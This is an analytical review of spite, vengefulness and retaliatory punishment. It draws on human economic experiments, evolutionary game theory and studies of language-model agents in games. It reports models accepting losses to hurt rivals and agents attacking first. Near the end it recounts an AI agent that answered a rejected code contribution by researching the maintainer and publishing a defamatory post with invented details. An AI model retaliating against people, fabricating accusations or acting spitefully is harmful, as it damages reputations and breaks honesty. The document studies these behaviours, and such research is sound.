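| C | 1 | −1 | no σ, except in a tie at exactly 1 |
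| D | −3 | −5 | σ above 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose option B at every turn, giving up 1 point each time to make the rival lose 5. In one explanation, Claude described B as positive-sum and said it also gave it a modest competitive edge. But option A produces 12 points in total and B only 6, so the competitive edge explains the choice better.

Choosing B doesn't require spite. A player with inequity aversion would also choose B if the weight on being behind, α, exceeded the weight on being ahead, β, by more than a half. The models may also have been trying to win. In an evaluation that ranks its participants, lowering a rival's score is as good as raising one's own, and a model may do this without valuing the rival's loss for its own sake.

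The experiment in *Outraged AI* offers some evidence against a fixed spite weight in DeepSeek-V3. With a σ above 0.2, the model would have given up as many as 3 points to wipe out the points of a divider who had shared equally. But the models generally accepted equal splits, so the competitive prompt seems a more likely explanation.

With another set of payoffs, Llama-4-Maverick went further and moved to options that imposed heavy losses on its rival even when doing so lowered its own score. The two such options gave it 2 and −1 points, and its rival −2 and −6. An agent with a constant σ would choose either of them only if its σ were above 2/3. In the single run that Ramamoorthy and colleagues present as an example of spite, a Qwen 3 model switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its rival, giving up 4 points to lower the rival's score by 8. Because the switch followed a provocation,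 it looks more like vengefulness than generalized spite. C is also a poor choice for an agent with any fixed spite weight, so the model may not have been weighing the two scores consistently.

Other choices were mistakes. A DeepSeek model picked an option that gave it −3 points and its rival −4, but its written explanation described the result as a one-point lead for the rival. The explanation also described the choice as a signal that the model would not let the rival exploit it. Such a signal might make sense in a longer game, but this was the model's last move.

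The models' individual choices in *neuralFOMO* are easier to interpret than its summary scores or labels. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe one score as measuring how much a model puts its own points first, but under their formula the score rises as the model gives up more points. They also describe Mistral-Small as cooperative because it reliably chooses B, but when Claude chooses B, they interpret it as seeking relative advantage.

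The models also answered questionnaires about envy, often dramatically. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, called it infuriating that a "lesser model" should surpass it. The questionnaire statements came from tests for people and presupposed envy, so a model that accepted the premise would give answers like these even if it were unwilling to give up a single point.

### Rates and prices compared

The table collects the main results on punishment. Cost sensitivity is relative to the human score in *Outraged AI*, so 100 percent would mean that price affected a model's choices as much as it affected people's. Only that experiment provides this comparison, because the others used one price throughout.

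| Model | Game | Punishment | Cost sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Bystander, price 0–9 (*Outraged AI*) | more often than people | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | same | more often than people | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | same | more often than people | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | same | more often than people | reversed |
| GPT-4o | Victim; bystander, price 6 (Li and Shirado) | 13%; 98% | one price |
| o1 | same | 4%; 59% | one price |
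| Gemini-2.0-Flash | same | 100%; 100% | one price |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | same | 74%; 81% | one price |
| DeepSeek-V3 | same | 90%; 95% | one price |
| DeepSeek-R1 | same | 79%; 100% | one price |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Public goods with rewards (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 6 for every 100 rewards | one price |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | Public goods (Teo) | aimed mostly at low contributors | one price |

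The points existed only in the prompt, so a model that "paid" 9 of them lost nothing. People in *Outraged AI* gave up real money, but very little, because a point was worth 0.01 yuan and even the most expensive punishment cost the punisher less than a tenth of a yuan. They still responded to the price more than any of the models did.

A model that readily gives up imaginary points might be less willing to spend a budget that it needs to finish a user's task. Experimenters could test this by letting an agent spend part of such a budget to punish another agent that had cheated it, and varying how much of the task it could still complete afterwards. If the agent punished just as often when doing so meant failing its user, there would be much stronger reason to worry that models barely respond to what they give up by punishing.

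Much of the evidence also comes from older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and the DeepSeek models of early 2025), and developers have since released far more capable ones. GPT-4o and o1 differ enough, as do DeepSeek-V3 and R1, that it would be unwise to guess how a newer model punishes from how its predecessors did.

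## Whether other agents notice the disposition and adjust

A responder who refuses anything below 4 units out of 10 gets better offers only from proposers who know that she would refuse. Suppose a fraction r of proposers detect her threshold and offer 4, while the rest assume she maximizes her payoff and offer 1, which she refuses. She earns 4r on average. A payoff-maximizer would earn 1, so the threshold benefits her only if r is above 1/4.

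The break-even point depends on what proposers offer when they know nothing about the responder. If they offer 3 by default, a maximizer earns 3 and r has to exceed 3/4. People in ultimatum experiments already offer strangers about 40 percent, so a threshold of 4 would gain a responder very little against them.

Proposers might know how common such responders are without being able to identify them. If a fraction q of responders refuse anything below 4, an offer of 1 earns the proposer 9(1 − q) on average, and an offer of 4 earns 6. Once q exceeds 1/3, the proposer does best to offer everyone 4. The threat of refusal then raises offers to the maximizers too, so no responder gains from being willing to carry it out.

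### Preferences that survive selection

Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, to study which dispositions would last. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes its two timescales. In the short run, preferences are fixed, and players reach an equilibrium in which each best satisfies her own preferences. In the long run, the preferences that bring the highest material payoffs spread. Whether vengefulness spreads therefore depends on the material payoffs it brings, not on how much a vengeful player enjoys her revenge.

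Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, separate two ways a disposition affects the payoff of the player who has it. The direct effect comes from her own behaviour, which no longer maximizes her payoff. The indirect effect comes from other players, who behave differently because they know her disposition.

An invented example shows both effects. Two firms, A and B, choose how much to produce, and each unit earns 12 minus their combined output. B maximizes its profit. A may have a spite weight σ towards B. When B doesn't know about A's spite, B produces 4, as it would against another profit maximizer.

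| A's spite | Output of A and B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| σ = 0.1, B doesn't know | 4.2 and 4 | 15.96 | 15.2 |
| σ = 0.1, B knows | 4.26 and 3.87 | 16.48 | 14.98 |
| σ = 1, B doesn't know | 6 and 4 | 12 | 8 |
| σ = 1, B knows | 6 and 3 | 18 | 9 |

If B knows that A will flood the market whatever happens, B's best reply is to cut its own output, and A earns more than a profit maximizer would. If B doesn't know, flooding the market lowers A's profit. Suppose A can't tell whether B has noticed. If A gives B's losses the same weight as its own profit (σ = 1), A comes out ahead only if B notices more than two-thirds of the time. If A gives them a tenth of that weight (σ = 0.1), about one time in ten is enough.

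A general theorem rests on the difference between those two figures. A player's profit curve is flat at its maximum, so a small departure from maximizing loses almost nothing, but B's reply changes roughly in proportion to A's spite. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distorted preference, some degree of the distortion benefits a player whose opponents can observe it. Selection then never leads to a population of pure maximizers. Distortions also survive in their example where players get only a noisy signal of each other's preferences.

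The theorem doesn't specifically support spite, because the helpful distortion could equally be altruism. Heifetz and colleagues note that a little spite is harmful where a little altruism is beneficial. Spite helped firm A because B backed down when A acted aggressively. In a game where aggression makes the other side more aggressive, a known tendency toward altruism would do better.

The proof also assumes that choices vary continuously, so it doesn't carry over to games with a short list of options. In an ultimatum game played in whole units, a responder with a σ of 0.1 still accepts 1 out of 10, so proposers have no reason to offer her more. She would need a much larger σ to hold out for 4, and a σ that large also makes the direct loss large.

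### What fails when preferences are hidden

If opponents can't observe preferences at all, the indirect effect disappears and only the loss remains. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) analyses this case, and Heifetz and colleagues list its model among several in which payoff-maximization is evolutionarily stable under that condition. In the example with the firms, a spiteful A that nobody can recognize earns 12 where a maximizer earns 16, so selection would remove the spiteful type.

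Dekel and colleagues found that under partial observation, a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, can stop being evolutionarily stable even if players only very rarely get a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that this result depends on the clarity of the signal. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable however often players receive it.

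So an occasional look at an opponent's source code might matter more than constant vague rumours, though it wouldn't always be enough. The responder with a threshold of 4 gives up 1 unit every time a proposer fails to recognize her, and she still needs a quarter of proposers to recognize her to break even.

Refusal can succeed without detection in one known way. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) studies a population in which everyone plays everyone else in both roles. Proposers choose between an equal split and a very small offer, and they know how many players are vengeful but not which ones.

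In a group of five players, each proposes a split of 10 units to each of the others. All five offer 1, but one player is vengeful and refuses offers that small. She earns 36 as a proposer, because the other four all accept, and nothing as a responder. Each of the others earns 27 as a proposer, because only three players accept, and 4 as a responder, for a total of 31. The vengeful player would have earned 40 by accepting, so her refusals lose her 4 units, but they lose each of the others 9. If success depends on doing better than the others, her type spreads. Once three of the five are vengeful, every proposer switches to an equal split to avoid being refused.

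In a group of N, a player who refuses offers of 1 out of 10 loses N − 1 units by refusing but gains an advantage of 9 as a proposer. Refusal therefore spreads only in groups of fewer than ten. In Forber and Smead's model, populations of this size also generate enough assortment for spite. Huck and Oechssler extend the result on refusal to large populations divided into small groups. Page and Nowak (2001) object that this result only explains why a responder would refuse less than 1/N of the sum. People often refuse 2 out of 10, which the result would explain only in groups of four or fewer.

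The result also depends on proposers adjusting their offers. When Huck and Oechssler give players fixed strategies, small offers almost always win because the population drifts towards lenient players, as it does in the model by Nowak and colleagues.

### Refusals that the proposer never feels

Some experiments help show why people refuse by hiding the refusal from the proposer or making it harmless to him. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gives up her own share, but the proposer keeps his. In the private version, he never learns that she refused. Refusing then can't punish him, teach him anything or reduce the inequality, so none of the five motives in the first section explains it.

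Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, nevertheless found that 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, with a similar rate in its private version, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. They conclude that anger or moral disgust commits people to behaving consistently, whatever the immediate consequences, and so maintains a reputation over time. That is close to what the commitment argument needs, since a proposer has most reason to fear a responder who would refuse even when refusing achieves nothing.

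Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, suspected that Yamagishi's participants had felt watched by the experimenters who handled their envelopes. They sent each responder alone into a cubicle to take the money or leave it in the envelope, which then went into a ballot box. Of the responders who decided alone, 31.3 percent refused 2 yuan out of 10. Having an experimenter stand in the cubicle raised the refusal rate to 58.3 percent.

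Even the 31.3 percent figure may not reflect anger. Ma and colleagues also asked participants which of nine imaginary offers they would accept. In the fully private condition, 35.9 percent said they would refuse 2 yuan, but 26.1 percent said they would refuse 9. Those who would refuse 9 yuan were not reacting to a stingy offer. Some may have felt bad about taking so much, or answered carelessly because no real money was involved.

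A later experiment found far fewer refusals. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, responders refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game, although they reported more anger in the impunity game. Proposers didn't know which game they were playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Yamagishi had attributed earlier low rates to experiments avoiding the words "accept" and "reject", but this experiment used those words and the rate was still low. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* likewise reports more refusals of unequal offers when refusing hurts the proposer.

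These rates suggest that between a fifth and a half of the people who refuse in an ultimatum game would also refuse when doing so could not reduce the proposer's payoff. Most of the others apparently care whether their refusal affects him. Some refusals may also be a way of telling him off. In *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, Xiao and Houser (2005) found that people used costly punishment more when they had less opportunity to express their emotions.

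### How an AI agent's disposition might become known

An AI agent's disposition could be much easier to detect than a person's temper, which shows in their face and reputation. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that other agents could in theory read an AI agent's code. Even an opponent who can't interpret the code could run a copy on many inputs, for example offering it 1 out of 10 to see how it responds. Unique identifiers for agents would allow reputation systems like those in online marketplaces. But Hammond and colleagues say that reading each other's code has yet to find practical applications, and that nobody has studied mutual simulation with real-world strategic agents.

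Knowing that two agents share weights would not be enough to predict what either will do, because an agent's operator also writes its prompt. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a one-word description of the agent as altruistic lowered the threshold. A developer's published specification of how its model should behave is even weaker evidence. The operator may also lie about which agent is running. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output could help detect such lies, but they wouldn't reveal a private instruction to give in at the last moment.

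An agent that would accept any offer benefits from looking tough. In the opening example, suppose a maximizer can imitate the signs that proposers look for. It gets 4 from the fraction r of proposers who look and accepts 1 from the rest, for an average of 1 + 3r. A genuine refuser averages 4r, which is less whenever some proposers don't look. As imitators multiply, the signs become less reliable. Once fewer than a third of the tough-looking agents are genuine, proposers do better by offering them all 1, and the genuine refusers get nothing.

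A disposition can therefore deter only as long as imitation is difficult or detection keeps up with it. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) criticizes earlier models for treating the observability of preferences as fixed, and lets the abilities to detect, conceal and feign preferences evolve alongside the preferences. Among AI agents, either detection or deception could prevail. An agent's disposition is hard to disguise if an opponent can test a copy of the agent many times, unless the copy can tell a test from a real negotiation.

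### Whether opponents would under-react

Macé and colleagues argue that a less spiteful aligned AI would not get much worse offers from its rivals, because other agents would detect its disposition imperfectly. They expect these agents to under-react systematically to changes in the AI's level of spite. The agents may lack information about what determines the AI's preferences, or they may have made commitments that don't depend on how spiteful it is.

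The logic is sound if opponents don't react. As long as offers stay fixed, an agent can only gain by accepting the ones it used to refuse, whether proposers think it is tough or soft. The disagreement is about how long offers stay fixed.

The argument from missing information is weaker for routine trade than for rare, serious conflicts. Opponents may know nothing about a developer's training data, but they can still learn from which offers its agents accept, as proposers did in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues. Conflicts that could destroy both sides, which are the main concern of Macé and colleagues, provide no such record. But an opponent would also put the most resources into inspecting the agent before a conflict of this kind.

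Earlier commitments, where they exist, are a good reason to expect no reaction. A proposer who has committed to offering 1 to everyone won't offer 4 to a spiteful responder, so her spite achieves nothing. But each time he meets one, he loses the 6 units he would have kept by offering 4. He recovers this loss only if the commitment persuades developers to build agents that accept 1. Like her threshold, his commitment can influence developers only if they know about it. Macé and colleagues offer no evidence on how common such commitments would be.

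They also give an argument that doesn't depend on under-reaction. They think attempts to reduce spite are most likely to matter if alignment fails. In that case, the agent that gets worse offers would be misaligned, and its losses would be no reason for regret.

Poor detection can also leave the opponent bearing the losses. In the earlier model of a fight over 1 unit, A accepts 0.40 if it has no spite and holds out for about 0.47 if its σ is 0.5. If B knows this, A gains 0.07. If B doesn't, it offers 0.40 and A fights. A still averages 0.40, but B falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Unlike the threshold in the ultimatum game, spite can therefore benefit A however rarely opponents detect it. At a detection rate of one half, A gains about 0.03 and fights destroy 0.10, on average. A developer who looked only at its own agent's results would see no reason to remove the spite.

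### When both sides have committed

Better detection doesn't help if both agents have already committed to a demand. Suppose two agents divide 10 units, and each is either firm or flexible. A firm agent insists on 6. A flexible agent notices this and takes the remaining 4, and two flexible agents split equally. Two firm agents get nothing, even if each detects that the other is firm, because neither can lower its demand.

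Suppose agents meet in random pairs to divide 10 points. Firm agents insist on 6, while flexible agents accept the remaining 4 from a firm partner and split evenly with each other. Two firm agents get nothing. If a fraction x of agents are firm, a firm agent earns 6(1 − x) on average and a flexible one earns 5 − x. These are equal when x is 1/5, so selection on payoffs leads to that share of firm agents, and 4 percent of meetings end with nothing. If firm agents insist on 9 instead, their share rises to 4/5, 64 percent of meetings end with nothing, and average earnings fall from 4.8 to 1.8. Firm agents do well only because flexible ones notice that they are firm and give way, so agents gain from making commitments when the rest of the population is good at giving way to them.

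It also rewards agents for committing first, before they learn what the other side has done. Hammond and colleagues mention such "commitment races" as one way incompatible commitments could lead to conflict. They add that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have been hard to stop. Hammond and colleagues compare it with an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. The pilots had done nothing that called for retaliation, so knowing about the system could not have deterred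 them from anything.

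## Whether retaliation ends a conflict or prolongs it

When an agent carries out a threat, its target may behave better, as most of the punished free riders in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups did, or it may hit back. Hitting back was difficult in their experiment because players never learned who had punished them. Later experimenters ran similar games in more countries and with less protection for punishers, and found that punishment often did much less good.

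### Punishing the people who contributed

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten periods with a punishment stage and ten without. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and players never learned who had punished them. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in some of the cities.

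| City | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions rose by at least a weakly significant amount in 11 cities, but did not change significantly in the other five. Students punished free riders fairly similarly everywhere. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Students in Boston hardly used it, while those in some other cities punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

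The same pattern appears across groups. For each extra point of average punishment aimed at free riders, a group's later contributions were about half a token higher. For each extra point of antisocial punishment, they were 1.3 to 2.2 tokens lower, depending on whether the estimate allows for differences between cities. These are correlations, and a group that was going to cooperate badly anyway would also contain more people inclined to punish contributors. But they suggest that a small amount of antisocial punishment can cancel the benefit of a much larger amount of punishment of free riders.

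Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one period gave out more antisocial punishment in the next, though this effect was clear in only seven of the cities and weaker or absent in the rest. Players didn't know who had punished them, so they had to guess, and high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) found no antisocial punishment in the first stage of an experiment that could have many punishment stages. They infer that antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is mostly "pre-emptive retaliation". When there is only one punishment stage, a free rider who expects to be punished has to retaliate before he knows whether anyone has punished him, whereas later stages would let him wait and find out.

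Herrmann and colleagues also suggest motives other than revenge. Some players may have wanted to finish ahead of the others, and some may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people are more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. With only 16 groups of students, it's hard to tell which of these national differences matter, if any.

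### When the punished can hit back

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), players learned after the punishment stage who had punished them and could punish those people in return. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

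The working-paper version, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports sessions in which the groups changed every period. In the last period, players who could punish and retaliate contributed 3.1 tokens on average, while players in a comparison session with ordinary punishment contributed 9.3. Without any punishment, the same two sets of players averaged 1.8 and 2.8. The comparison session had only 12 players, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

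The effect over all ten periods is less clear than the working paper suggests. It reports that punishment with counter-punishment raised average contributions by 5 percent, from 3.59 to 3.77. But the three session averages it lists (6.80, 2.47 and 5.83) have a mean of 5.03, a rise of 40 percent. Ordinary punishment raised contributions by 51 percent in the comparison session. If the 40 percent figure is right, the main harm from counter-punishment came towards the end, when contributions fell instead of staying steady.

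Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated the use of a second punishment stage for revenge from its use against people who failed to punish free riders. In Rennes, 120 students played 20 periods in fixed groups of four, with six groups in each version of the game. The versions differed in what players learned before they could punish again.

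| Version | What players learn about earlier punishment | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no second chance to punish | 15.5 |
| No Revenge | who punished the other players | 16.2 |
| Full Information | who punished whom | 10.6 |
| Revenge Only | who punished them | 7.2 |
| Six-stage | who punished whom, with five punishment stages | 9.9 |

Players punished those who had been too lenient, but this raised contributions only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Revenge lowered contributions sharply whether or not players could also punish leniency. In Revenge Only, players earned an average of 19.94 tokens per period, almost the same as the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. With five punishment stages, they earned even less.

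Players assigned 4.1 punishment points per period in the version with five stages, compared with 1.5 in the baseline, but some of that increase may have come from cheaper punishment rather than feuding. Assigning ten points to one player in a single stage cost 30 tokens, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. The price per point reset to its lowest level at each new stage, so spreading the ten points over five stages cost only 10 tokens.

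Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, studied pairs who played a game repeatedly and could punish each other. The players who earned most rarely punished. This fits the view that punishing starts fights that leave the punisher worse off. But a player with an uncooperative partner would both earn less and have more reason to punish, so punishing may not have caused the lower earnings.

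In Nikiforakis and Engelmann's *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (2011), players' actions determined the number of punishment stages, with few limits on who could punish whom. An earlier version, *Feuds in the Laboratory*, describes a treatment in which punishers could not avoid the risk of revenge. Most players saw the danger and acted to prevent feuds. But when a feud could carry over into later periods, they did this largely by punishing much less, and cooperation and earnings fell further and further behind those of groups where nobody could avenge a punishment.

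A group with few feuds may therefore be one in which free riders have deterred their punishers. The threat of retaliation works as expected under the case for commitment, but here it protects free riders. More time doesn't seem to solve the problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis had groups play for 30 periods with a similarly wide choice of punishments, and these groups did not overtake groups without punishment in earnings. Groups with punishment did overtake them in the 50-period experiment, where nobody could take targeted revenge.

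### What keeps punishment short

Anonymity only partly protects punishers from retaliation. Players in the No Revenge treatment didn't know who had punished them, but they punished the people who had punished others most, apparently assuming that these people had probably punished them too. Denant-Boemont and colleagues call this blind vengeance. It may do more damage per act than informed revenge, since some of it hits people who never punished the person retaliating.

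A rising price also limits punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's game, each punishment point took 2.5 tokens from a target who had earned 25. The first point cost the punisher 1 token and the fifth cost 3, so an angry player with a spite weight (σ) of 1 would stop after four. Herrmann and colleagues used a flat price, at which the same player would have no reason to stop before the limit of ten.

Nikiforakis allowed only people who had received punishment to act in his final stage, because otherwise players could have waited to punish until nobody could retaliate. The six-stage game had no such rule. Its players assigned 1.6 points on average in the first punishment stage and 0.5 in the second, but the average then rose gradually to 0.8 in the fifth. Some of them were probably waiting until it was safest to punish, though accumulating grievances would produce the same rise.

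In contrast to the results above, letting players punish punishers increased cooperation and earnings in an experiment by the economist Louis Putterman. This happened when everyone knew the full history of who had punished whom, anyone could punish anyone, and neither type of stage, punishment or contribution, greatly outnumbered the other. The six-stage game met the first two conditions but had five punishment stages for every contribution stage. Under the right rules, a group can punish members who punish unjustly, but a feud between two agents has no third party to do this.

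Punishment is more likely to end a dispute if the person punished accepts that it was deserved. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger led people to retaliate when others punished them, while guilt restrained them and made them cooperate more afterwards. Guilt requires some agreement about what was wrong. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) argue that feuds can start where several rules are plausible. Suppose one member of a group benefits twice as much from a shared pool as the others do. Some members may think everyone should contribute equally, and others that she should contribute more. If those who think she should contribute more punish her for giving an equal share, she regards the punishment as unprovoked and retaliates, which they treat as a second offence on top of free riding.

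### A misread action

Retaliation can also start with a mistake. Suppose agent A does something harmless, but agent B interprets it as an attack that took 8 units. Each agent then returns some fraction of the last harm it perceived, real or not, and neither discovers the mistake.

| | Harm in the first six replies (B, A, B, A, B, A) | Total if the exchange continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both return all of it | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | no limit |
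| B returns all, A returns half | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 | 24 |
| Both return half | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 8 |

The exchange dies out whenever the product of the two fractions is less than 1, so one restrained agent is enough to end it. But the restrained agent ends up worse off than the other. In the middle row, A suffers 16 units and inflicts 8, although it had done nothing wrong.

Returning harm in full also leaves no margin for error about the size of each harm. If both agents overestimate what they suffer by half, A counts the first reply of 8 as 12 and returns 12. B counts that as 18 and returns 18, and the harm keeps growing. Two agents that try to return half and make the same error return three-quarters. The total damage doubles from 8 to 16, but the exchange still ends.

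However, restraint weakens deterrence. An opponent that can gain 6 units by making its victim lose 8 will do so if it expects to lose only 4 in return, but not if it expects to lose 8. An agent that returns half of the harm deters only opponents that gain less than half of what their victim loses. Whether full or partial retaliation works better therefore depends on how common misreadings are compared with profitable opportunities for exploitation.

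People in Nikiforakis's experiment returned, on average, well under half of the punishment they received, counting unanswered punishments as zero. In the sessions with changing groups, they answered about a quarter of punishments. Just over half of the replies used the same number of points as the original punishment, and 13 percent used more. If every later exchange followed this pattern, most feuds would be short. But the experiment allowed only one reply, so it can't show whether people calm down or get angrier as a dispute goes on.

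### Models that forgive and models that don't

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defected in every later round after the other player defected once. This is much harsher than answering each defection with one defection.

In a hypothetical game, agents A and B play ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they always cooperated, they would earn 60 points in total. Suppose A defects by accident in the second round. If both agents simply copy the other's last move, they take turns defecting from then on and earn 51 in total. If each defects permanently once the other has defected, they earn 30. If both overlook a single defection, they go back to cooperating and earn 59.

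Permanent defection isn't necessarily vengeful, though. Defecting earns more than cooperating in any single round of this game, so an agent loses nothing in that round by refusing to forgive. If its partner goes back to cooperating, the unforgiving agent collects 5 points each time instead of 3. GPT-4 may have been punishing its partner, but it may also have concluded that the partner was untrustworthy, or found an excuse to take more points. To show vengefulness, an experiment would have to make continued retaliation less profitable than forgiveness, for example by deducting points from an agent each time it punishes.

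Shi and colleagues' own experiments used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games. In every round, each agent made a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards, it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish.

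In the first round of this game, every Claude agent broke its announcement. This gave the agents grounds to retaliate, but they broke only 6 percent of their announcements in the second round and between 12 and 28 percent in later rounds. Their average trust rose from 1.0 to 2.9. In a public goods game, Claude's trust rose from 1.0 to 4.2 as the agents began to keep their word. The GPT-5.2 agents kept breaking at least 90 percent of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, and their trust stayed near 1.

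Claude's recovery is encouraging but doesn't directly test forgiveness. All the agents in a group broke their word together, so there was no single offender to punish. A broken announcement may also harm nobody. Llama agents, for example, routinely announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited everyone. In a better test, experimenters would have one agent commit a harmful betrayal after the group had cooperated for several rounds, and then have that agent behave well.

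Mixing models caused a different problem, because some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues don't report that this led to retaliation, but it could. One model may treat as a broken promise what another treats as ordinary bluffing, and each would then respond as if the other had started the dispute.

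### Attacks that answered nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, put GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model in a game where each agent chooses in every period to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The game ends after the first period in which anyone attacks, or after ten peaceful periods. Chupilkin ran each version of the game 20 times with each model.

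| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks that came in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that don't know how long the game lasts | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents that know it lasts ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 43% | 33 of 34 |

None of these attacks was retaliation, since even the late ones came after periods in which nobody had attacked. The rules also gave victims no chance to reply afterwards. High rates of attack therefore don't show that these models are vengeful, or how they would behave if an opponent could hit back. Nor does the game test the case for deterrence, which depends on the attacker expecting a response.

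Chupilkin describes many of the attacks as pre-emptive, and the agents' written reasoning partly supports this. GPT-5's stated reasons for attacking included avoiding the worst payoff, but also getting the best outcome if the others did nothing. In any single period, attacking is better whatever the other side does, so greed and fear could both lead an agent to attack. Researchers could separate these motives by lowering the reward for attacking a peaceful opponent until peace is better. An agent that still attacked would then be acting out of fear, or possibly spite.

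The models differed a lot. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent game of unknown length, with or without messages, but when the length was known, at least one agent attacked in every Sonnet game. Many agents in the known-length version used backward induction. They expected an attack in the tenth period, so they saw no reason to wait in any earlier one.

Nearly all the attacks came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages, so reassuring words can't explain most of the fall from 65 to 43 percent when messaging was allowed. The prospect of talking later may have made peace seem more achievable, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the game sound more cooperative.

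### The agent whose code was refused

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the changes. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched for personal information about him, and responded with a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice against AI. The post presented some invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including to "fight back".

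The agent later apologized in the discussion of its code and in another post, and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh wrote his reply mostly to explain how to contribute usefully to future agents that might read the page.

This was retaliation, whatever the motive, and it resembles the disputes over norms in the human experiments. The refusal was routine under the project's rules but unjust by the standard in the agent's post, that maintainers should judge code only on its merits. The response was disproportionate on either view, because a rejected contribution is a small loss, while an attack on someone's reputation can harm them for years.

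The motive is much harder to establish. Shambaugh reads the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it instrumental. It could also have been vengeful, or an imitation of the many indignant posts about gatekeepers online. The apology doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. An agent that wanted its code accepted might apologize once the attack had backfired, and a model that plays whatever part the conversation suggests might apologize as soon as people criticized it. The agent also gave up nothing obvious by publishing the post, so the case isn't evidence of *costly* punishment.

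It is also unclear how far the agent acted on its own. It appears to have run on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with a personality described in a text file. Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that no human had told the agent to attack him, but when he wrote his account he didn't know who had deployed it, which model it used or what its personality file contained. An operator could have asked for the post, or written a combative personality weeks earlier and then stopped paying attention. An operator's account would be useful but hard to fully trust, since the operator has an interest in who gets blamed.

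The agent's logs would show what instructions it had received before the refusal. Even with the logs, one would have to run the same model many times, with and without the personality file, to tell whether the attack came from the model, the file or chance. One incident also doesn't show how often agents do this. Shambaugh describes closing such contributions as routine and knew of no earlier case like his, so most refused agents presumably didn't retaliate.

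## Whether training produces spite and vengefulness

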